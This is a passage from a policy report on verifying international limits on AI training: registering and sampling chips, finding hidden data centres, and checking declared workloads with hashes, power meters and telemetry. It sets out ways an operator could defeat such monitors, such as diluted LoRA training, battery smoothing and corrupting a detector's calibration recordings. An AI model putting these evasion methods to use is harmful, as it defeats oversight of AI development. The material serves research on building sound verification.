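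The AI chip supply chain depends on only a few companies, even beyond ASML's machines and TSMC's processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore see nearly all new AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory, as well as special circuits for multiplying matrices.

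*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because inspectors may not recognise every worrying data centre but can follow chips from production through each resale. A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

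### Following a chip from factory to destruction

The MIRI draft treaty contains most of the steps of a workable procedure:

1. Each state declares where its AI chips are, how many it has of each type, and how their owners have connected them. It must update the list at least every 90 days.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro.
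3. They enter each chip's serial number in a register. They can also fit numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a server, as nuclear inspectors do with containers of nuclear material.
4. They visit declared sites, choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.
5. An owner who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice, and inspectors may watch the transfer.
6. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction and issued a certificate.

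New chips would enter the register at the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, then check whether its reported output was plausible. Under the MIRI draft, production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

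Existing chips are harder, because companies bought them before anyone kept a register. Although the treaty text gives 120 days for every cluster above 16 H100s, a schedule in the appendix is much slower for small ones. It expects authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take about two years. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the performance of one Nvidia H100.)

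For now, counting chips depends on people visiting buildings. Chips might eventually report their own location, but Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop security features that could resist a state cheating in secret, and the owners of existing chips could decline the software update that adds location reporting.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every one. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. If inspectors check 300 entries at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%.

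| Missing from a register of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing, so 300 would also detect a 1% loss among 20 million registered chips. But that loss would be 200,000 chips, enough for a very large secret project. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 1,000 of the 20 million were missing, inspectors would need to check about 60,000. They could reduce the work by concentrating on owners with a reason to cheat, as long as they still checked some of the others at random.

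The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose the entries themselves and the owner does not learn which ones until all transfers have stopped. A missing chip does not prove cheating. If clerks had entered one chip in 200 wrongly, 300 checks would find at least one mistake 78% of the time, even in an honest country. A missing chip should therefore lead to a fuller count at that site before anyone makes an accusation.

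This method finds registered chips that are missing from the building. To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to pick machines from the racks and look up their numbers in the register. They also need to know that they have seen the whole building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking data centres for hidden rooms by comparing each building with its design, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors do at nuclear plants.

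### Chips missing from the records

Sales records can show roughly how many chips a country should have. Suppose its factories and imports have supplied 2 million, and it has exported 150,000 and destroyed 50,000, which should leave 1.8 million. If it declares 1.78 million, 20,000 are unaccounted for. This may be a bookkeeping error if the records could be wrong by 2%, or 40,000 chips. But 20,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), the limit in the MIRI draft, in about a day and a half.

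Public estimates are much less accurate than 2%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from its data that Epoch had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million untraced. Governments that could demand sales records should do better, but a million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

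Smuggled chips make the Chinese total especially uncertain, and Epoch leaves them out of its figures. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is too wide for an inspector to use in checking whether a Chinese declaration was complete. Even 100,000 H100s would be enough for a very large training run if someone gathered them in one place, although buyers have probably scattered them among many sites.

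Declaring smuggled chips would be a problem for Beijing, because an honest register would show which Chinese companies had bought them, and the United States could use it to punish those companies and their suppliers. The two governments might need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a deadline. American politicians would probably object, but without an amnesty the owners would have a strong reason to leave smuggled chips off the register.

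### China's own production

China's domestic chips are a smaller gap in the count at present. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's leading AI chip company. That ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

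Imports matter more for now. The Council calculates that if the United States exported 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The sales would be legal and recorded, so the chips would at least be easy to register.

Huawei's output is still too large to ignore. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia, which probably runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. American officials can ask TSMC and SK Hynix for sales records but have no such access to the records of Chinese factories, so inspectors would have to work inside those factories. China would want the same access to the records of Nvidia and TSMC, because American companies hold most of the chips and could lend some to a secret government project. Checking each other's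 domestic enforcement may be harder for the United States and China than the technical work, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two countries would do it.

### Looking for undeclared sites

States can search for undeclared data centres without the host country's permission, using what arms controllers call national technical means. These include satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers and several kinds of business record in this category.

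| Source | What it can show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, a substation, new construction | No help from the state concerned |
| Thermal images | Waste heat from a large site | No help from the state concerned |
| Electricity data | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | Grid records, or spies |
| Customs records | Imports of chips and parts beyond what declared sites need | Exporting countries that share their data |
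| Financial records | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Banks that report them |
| Intelligence | Plans, messages, and specialists who change jobs or disappear from view | Agents and intercepts |
| Whistleblowers | What a site is for and who runs it | Protection and a safe way to report |

Satellites are very good at finding large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the group had used satellite images and permits to cover an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, at 86 sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites accounted for about 15% when the database launched. A small team did this without secret intelligence, so spy agencies can presumably do more. But few of the sites' owners were trying to hide them, and many had announced their projects.

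Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably identify sites only above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers, which would look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres, but a 1 MW site's cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's. Wasil and colleagues had been optimistic in 2024 about thermal images, because chips give off a lot of heat.

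Their figure of 10 MW comes mainly from one public study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are very weak evidence of where the detection limit is, and classified satellites may do better. But nobody had tried to disguise these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

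Electricity use narrows the search for undeclared AI chips, but someone usually still has to look inside a site to confirm what it is. A site that draws 10 MW around the clock might be an AI data centre, but it might also be an ordinary data centre, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines.

A search therefore works best when it combines several sources. Suppose a country has 30,000 buildings that could hold a small cluster, and one of them does. A satellite search flags that building but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, leaving about 300 to check. With the 20 inspections a year that the MIRI draft allows, inspectors choosing at random would have a 7% chance of visiting the building with the cluster. If electricity records ruled out nine in ten of the wrongly flagged buildings, about 31 would remain and the chance would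 rise to 65%.

People can find sites that are too small for satellites to detect. Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful even for clusters of 16 chips, and they expect many whistleblowers because states would sign an AI treaty only if fear of AI were widespread. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious because a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Rewards might encourage more people to come forward. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to, and three people shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch. A scientist in a secret state project would risk prison or worse, so an AI agreement would probably also have to offer asylum.

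### Breakout time

How quickly inspectors need to find a site depends on its breakout time, which is how long a party would take to reach the forbidden result after it began to cheat. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40% of that. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Cluster | Size of training run | Time | Power | Visible from outside? |
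|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 1.4 MW | Probably not |
| 100,000 chips | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 140 MW | Yes, usually while still under construction |

Scher and colleagues estimate about 12 days for the smaller cluster, because they assume its chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run at 50% of capacity. The larger run is about 25 times the size of outside estimates for GPT-4, and would take the smaller cluster about 40 years. Building a site for the larger run can take up to two years, so other states would have much longer than 145 days to notice.

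A cluster of 100,000 chips could also pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. If a state openly broke the MIRI treaty in a declared data centre, a register updated every 90 days would be no help, and the other parties would depend on checks of how the chips were used.

An agreement also needs more trust when breakout time is shorter. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies together have a 30% chance each month of discovering a hidden training run. They would catch a 145-day run before it finished 82% of the time, but a 29-day run only 29% of the time. In the earlier example where racing alone is worth 5, a state would need to be about 7% confident that its rival would hold back if a run took 145 days, and more than 80% confident if it took 29.

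A higher compute limit would make an agreement easier to police, because a cheat would need more chips or more time to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A cheat with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one with 1,000 chips would need about 80 years. But that limit would also allow training runs that use 50 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and nobody knows whether those would be safe.

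### How better algorithms wear down a limit

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall 27-fold in three years to bar the same capability. The table shows how the clusters in the previous example would shrink if cheats used the same chips for the same number of days.

| Years later | Limit needed | Chips for the 29-day run | Power for the 29-day run | Power for the 145-day run |
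|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 140 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 | 0.47 MW | 47 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 | 0.16 MW | 16 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 | 0.05 MW | 5 MW |

After about two and a half years, even the larger project falls below the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect it. Newer hardware would speed this up, because the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. If factory monitoring succeeded, a secret project would have only the chips it started with, and some of those would fail. But this would help only a little. If a fifth of the hidden chips broke each year while algorithms improved threefold, the project would still become 2.4 times as capable every year.

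If the MIRI draft's ban on research cut the annual gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the limit would have to fall only about 3.4-fold over three years. Koopmanschap and Barten call for studies of how much such a ban could achieve. Until that is known, an agreement that relies on counting chips should probably be treated as a way to gain a few years.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that states can count dangerous things in each other's territory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but the record covers only a few known attempts to cheat and would not include any that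 went undetected.

Earlier, weaker nuclear inspection systems did fail. For decades, the IAEA mainly checked the sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then gave the agency stronger powers to look elsewhere, but outside information remained important. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. In every such case that Baker found, the state abandoned its programme or was caught before it produced a weapon.

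Baker concludes that verifying rules on large-scale AI training could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepare for it. That preparation would include developing secure ways to inspect chips and starting with a limited system that they can expand. The United States and the Soviet Union expanded their inspections in this way, checking each other's intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

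The comparison with nuclear inspections is less favourable for undeclared sites. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Companies have made millions of AI chips, and a chip that is switched off gives off nothing. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if enough plutonium for one bomb goes missing, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks. An AI inspectorate would face a similar deadline for 1,000 chips, and that number would shrink every year. But far fewer factories can make advanced chips than can process uranium, which would help the inspectorate.

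### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A country can break a treaty for years if there are no inspections and the forbidden work fits into ordinary-looking laboratories, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He revealed that Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, was running a weapons programme that included work on plague. Western governments had suspected something, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but had badly underestimated the programme. It employed tens of thousands of people and had been breaking the treaty since the treaty took effect in 1975.

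The wait for inspections was about 14 months, though it is often given as two years. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had had months to prepare. The experts saw equipment that made little sense for defensive research, but they found no weapons, and Soviet officials denied everything. The experts did not enter the military laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how Russia agreed in September 1992 to open those too but never did. Western governments learned much of the rest from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected in 1992.

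*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to the lack of verification and to reliance on states' reports about themselves. The delay after the defection is just as worrying for AI, because in 14 months a secret project could complete the 145-day training run about three times, or the 29-day run about 15 times. A large AI cluster would be much easier to see from space than a laboratory growing plague bacteria, but a cluster of 1,000 chips might not be.

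An AI agreement would therefore need both a right to inspect and a deadline for granting access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the other state cannot refuse. Yet no state did so in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring a fixed number of short-notice inspections every year, whether or not anyone suspected a violation.

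## Checking what declared data centres are used for

A state could admit inspectors on time, show them every registered chip, and still be training a forbidden model on those chips. A server that trains a model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors can't read everything on the servers, because the code, data and model weights are what a rival would most like to steal. Most proposals therefore let the operator describe its own work and give the inspectors ways to test the description.

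*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, proposed an early design in three parts. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run that was detailed enough to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large stock outside the system. Later schemes keep much of this structure but differ over who makes the record and how far inspectors can rely on it.

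### One check, step by step

Suppose a company declares that a site with 10,000 H100 chips spent 30 days running an existing model for its customers.

The company first commits to a record of the work. It runs each piece of the record, such as a request, an answer or a program, through a formula that produces a short string called a hash. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The company gives the inspectors the hashes and keeps the data. The inspectors can then be sure that the company has not rewritten the record since, but they still don't know whether it was true or complete when the company made it.

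Next, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the company must produce the data behind each one. The arithmetic is the same as for finding missing chips in a register. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that checking 3,200 hashes would give a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1%, however large the site. This assumes that the company can't predict which hashes will be chosen and that each record covers a similar amount of computing, since otherwise the company could put the forbidden work into a few very large records.

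Machines that both sides trust then repeat the chosen pieces of work. If the results match, the declared program and data produce the declared output. But the same model can give slightly different answers each time it runs on the same input, so the inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheat could hide small changes within it. A match also doesn't show that the agreement allows the work. The inspectors would have to run further tests on the model or data to find that out.

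Finally, the inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for only 90% of that, the missing tenth is about 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for one training run at the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. Inspectors enforcing that limit would need to account for well over 90% of the site's work. They would also need to know how busy the chips were without relying on the company's figures.

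### How much a power meter can rule out

An outside power meter is the obvious tool, because every calculation uses energy. The difficulty is that calculations use different amounts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how an operator could exploit this. It could do the declared work in an unusually cheap way and spend the saved energy on hidden work, leaving the total unchanged. The most hidden work that the energy total allows is

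[(r₁ − r₀)C + E] / h

Here C is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy each might use, E is the uncertainty about the energy the machine uses apart from its calculations, and h is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia A100 chips, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. Meter readings therefore could not rule out hidden work equal to, at the theoretical maximum, 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. In practice, Kimpson and colleagues hid operations equal to 41% of capacity.

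The ceiling would fall to 0.34 if inspectors could rerun the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed. It would fall to 0.071 if the hidden work also had to resemble real language-model computing, because the operations that use the least energy only multiply zeros. A better estimate of the machine's other energy use would lower it to 0.059. But inspectors have no reliable way to observe the clock speed yet, and without it, rerunning the work leaves the ceiling at about 1.

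Even 0.059 may be too high for a strict limit. If the same figure held for H100s, the site in the example could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. This would matter much less under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. For a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, inspectors would also need evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing.

### Telling training from ordinary use

When a model answers a question, it runs only forwards, from the input to the answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, and a step that updates them. Both leave traces in a chip's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls rhythmically.

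Four studies in 2026 tested whether these traces reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. They tested nine types of chip and 20 families of methods for disguising training. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a state could falsify them unless the chips had extra protection. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on that software by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip.

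Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained his program only on the declared work, so that it would flag anything else and he would not have to guess how an operator might disguise training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre and looked for the rhythm of training in its readings.

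| Test | Signal | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cable | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of training caught, in five-second samples | Also at least 99.9% |
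| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of training caught, in five-minute samples | 27% of samples caught, but 87% of runs within a day |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise for the first two methods to detect. The operator trains only a small part of the model and mixes this training with a lot of ordinary use. Kimpson did not test this disguise, so his higher figure does not show that his method is better.

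False alarms would be a serious problem on a large site. Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flagged 3.06% of innocent runs. At that rate, checking 10,000 chips doing innocent work once each would produce about 300 false alarms. Kimpson recorded only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but that rate would still produce about 27,000 alarms a day on 10,000 chips. It is also very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. Inspectors would probably have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

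His monitor can also fail without warning. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he hid in declared work, typically within three seconds. But its alarm threshold is set from roughly 28 minutes of recordings of permitted work, which must be honest. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on honest work, so an inspector would have noticed nothing wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with hidden training of their own.

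The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. The most effective one against the simulated meter varied the amount of work in each training step. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result. If the same held for large models, a secret run that would have taken 29 days would take 56, giving other states more time to discover it.

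The data-centre result is encouraging because a meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. But it comes from simulated data, and 13% of the best-disguised runs went undetected for a whole day. An operator could also install batteries to smooth out the power use, which would cost money but not slow the training. Some innocent work has a similar pattern of power use, so an alarm could only be a reason to investigate further.

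### Making the record trustworthy

Sensors can show that something is wrong, but inspectors still need a record that the operator can't falsify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) describes two ways to get one. In both, the operator's data centre produces hashes of its code, data and models, and software checks the originals in a neutral data centre that the states jointly build and guard. Each government would see the result of the check but not the other's data.

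The first way relies on confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, runs only signed built-in software, and can issue a signed report of its state. But the feature did not yet work across many chips at once, so it could not be used to verify a full frontier training run. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will have broader support.

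The second way is to put new equipment on the network. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would also remove ways for an operator to hide a message, such as in the exact timing of data packets or in unused space in their headers. Optical splitters would let both sides watch the same signals, so they would not need to agree on a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

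Nobody has built the gateway yet. It is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the building unnoticed, not to stop the work itself. Guards would have to make sure that no other cable, radio or storage device took them out of the building. The design does not include the later step of repeating the work to check whether the record is true.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a third design, which would seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor that checks and encrypts the chip's data. If anyone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Unlike an ordinary software log, this would protect the monitoring equipment from an operator with physical access. Researchers do not appear to have published tests of how often such a case would miss tampering or disable a chip by mistake.

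### What could be ready, and when

Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

Under these assumptions they reached three main findings. Many agreements could be verified without speculative technology, including rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, face much greater technical and political difficulties. Research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. Their estimates for particular agreements were:

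| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

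An exclusive joint project on superintelligence would also need the rules on data centres in the fourth row, so the "yes" for pooled resources is less reassuring than it looks.

The timetable depends heavily on the method. Putting a new security feature into AI chips would require companies such as Nvidia and Huawei to cooperate, and the new chips would then take several years to replace the old ones. Rival states would also find it hard to prove that the feature had no hidden purpose, because fully examining a finished advanced chip would destroy it. Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install. States could jointly make simpler equipment in older factories, which would make it easier to inspect.

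### Six layers

None of these tools is reliable enough to use alone. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends six largely independent layers, so that an operator that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The readiness column also draws on the 2026 studies.

| Layer | What it does | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Log and certify a chip's work | Partly available; suppliers may be untrustworthy |
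| Network taps | Check data passing between chips | Designs; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Physical sensors | Measure power, to compare with work that trusted machines have checked | Tests on single chips and simulations; also needs trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Available now; depends on how loyal the participants are |
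| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | Available now; some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Uses agents, hacking and intercepts | Available now; other states can't easily check the evidence |

If each of the six layers catches 40% of violations, independently of the others, the chance that all six miss a given violation is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so together they catch about 95%. If every layer misses the same violations, the six together catch only 40%, the same as one layer alone.

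The truth is probably somewhere in between, since some layers share weaknesses. A state that chose a small and very loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign agents together. Tampering with the trusted machines could undermine both the network taps and the sensors. If the three layers that rely on people failed together, and so did the taps and sensors, there would be only three independent checks. Their combined chance of detecting a violation would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

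Money would therefore be better spent on layers that fail for different reasons than on several versions of the same device. For example, American and Chinese teams could build separate trusted machines and compare the results. Governments should also test the layers together, because testing each device separately would not reveal a trick that defeats them all. In a joint test, one team would try to cheat while another used every tool it had to catch it.

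### What remains hard to check

Research on algorithms is hard to detect because an early experiment may need only a few chips for a few hours. The RAND paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A complete record would show which program ran, but someone would still have to judge whether it was an improved training method or a routine change to a product.

Reinforcement learning is hard to detect for another reason. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts are ordinary use of the model, with only occasional updates between them, so the workload looks much like the diluted LoRA disguise. The four detection studies concentrated on other kinds of training, so their success rates may be too optimistic for reinforcement learning.

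Inspectors could detect an undeclared update by repeating the work, because the changed model would give different answers from the declared one. But an operator could export the attempts and use them to update a copy of the model at a small secret site. The declared data centre's records would then be accurate, and to discover the violation, inspectors would have to find out where the attempts went and how they were used.

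AI systems that do AI research present a similar problem. If a company declares that it is running an existing model, and uses that model to design a better one, recomputing the model's answers will confirm the declaration. To detect the research, inspectors would need to examine the content of the requests, perhaps with a program in the neutral data centre. A large enough random sample would probably include some forbidden requests, but the program would still have to recognise them. A request to make code run faster could come from an online shop or an AI laboratory, and a developer could split a research project into hundreds of such requests.

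Military sites are politically the hardest to check. The chip in a drone matters little for a limit on large training runs, but a military data centre could be the best place to hide such a run. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI facilities away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can enter without seeing that equipment. They also want researchers to study data centres in movable containers, which could still be monitored after the army moved them to an undisclosed location. Neither idea would help much if a government refused to allow any outside equipment at its military sites.

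### Whether the tools will come too late

Sceptics can draw much of their case from the reports that propose these verification schemes. The RAND paper says that it will probably be possible to evade chip features and attached devices until research has advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues said in 2025 that rules on data centres could not be verified immediately, and their more confident estimate assumed five years of serious effort. If AI can replace a company's research staff in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, states will have to negotiate agreements that rely on whistleblowers, interviews, spies and a few prototypes for verification.

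The 2026 tests do not remove this objection. The largest machines that Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight chips, and two of the other studies used a single H200. A state would also have much more time and money to defeat the equipment than the researchers did.

The main reply is that progress has been slow partly because few people have worked on the problem. The same company hosted the H200 for both single-chip studies, and most of the papers have only two or three authors. A government programme could pay for larger tests and develop several devices at once. This reply is persuasive about building the equipment, but less so about getting rival states to trust it. A working gateway might take months to build, but those states' specialists could need years to satisfy themselves that it has no hidden weakness.

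Governments could shorten the delay by testing the equipment in a few commercial data centres before they agree on any limits. If a treaty became urgent before the equipment was ready, they could use a cruder rule and disconnect any large cluster whose owner could not account for its work. Inspectors can check that a machine is off much more easily than they can tell what a running one is doing. But owners would lose the income from those chips, and some of the work stopped would be harmless or useful, so governments would probably accept such a rule only in an emergency.

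## Deciding how much each side must reveal

Even a simple rule, such as disconnecting any computing cluster whose owner can't account for what it is doing, would require each state to show a rival some of its most secret buildings. The rival would suspect cheating if it saw too little, but seeing too much could help it steal a model or plan an attack.

### The transparency–security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off. They argue that states rarely make such agreements because inspectors checking for cheating would also see things that help the other side win a war. Fear of cheating alone can't explain it, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

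In their model, one state might arm secretly while another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to the arming state than being punished. Monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and a successful one is obvious. If the rival learns of the attempt, the arming state loses its reward for complying, which is worth at most S. Ignoring the small discount on later payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating only if

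[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The transparency requirement is the minimum share of unsuccessful attempts that monitoring must catch. Suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2. The requirement is then a third if an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, and about 88% if the chance is 20%.

There is also a maximum amount that the arming state can reveal, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. The monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the agreement. If the arming state can safely allow inspections that catch 60% of attempts, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. If inspections revealed only whether the arming state was complying, the two states could always agree, however decisive the weapon.

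Superintelligence looks like a hard case because successful cheating could bring enormous gains and the inspected site would contain very valuable secrets. An AI inspector who copied the model weights would have the weapon itself, whereas a nuclear inspector who learns too much may help an enemy attack a missile base.

### The evidence from earlier arms control

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which both guarded him and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show that his officials worried about what inspectors would learn. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the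 United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, and spies could see it in the dockyard, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused to accept inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its military stocks were. That discovery might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

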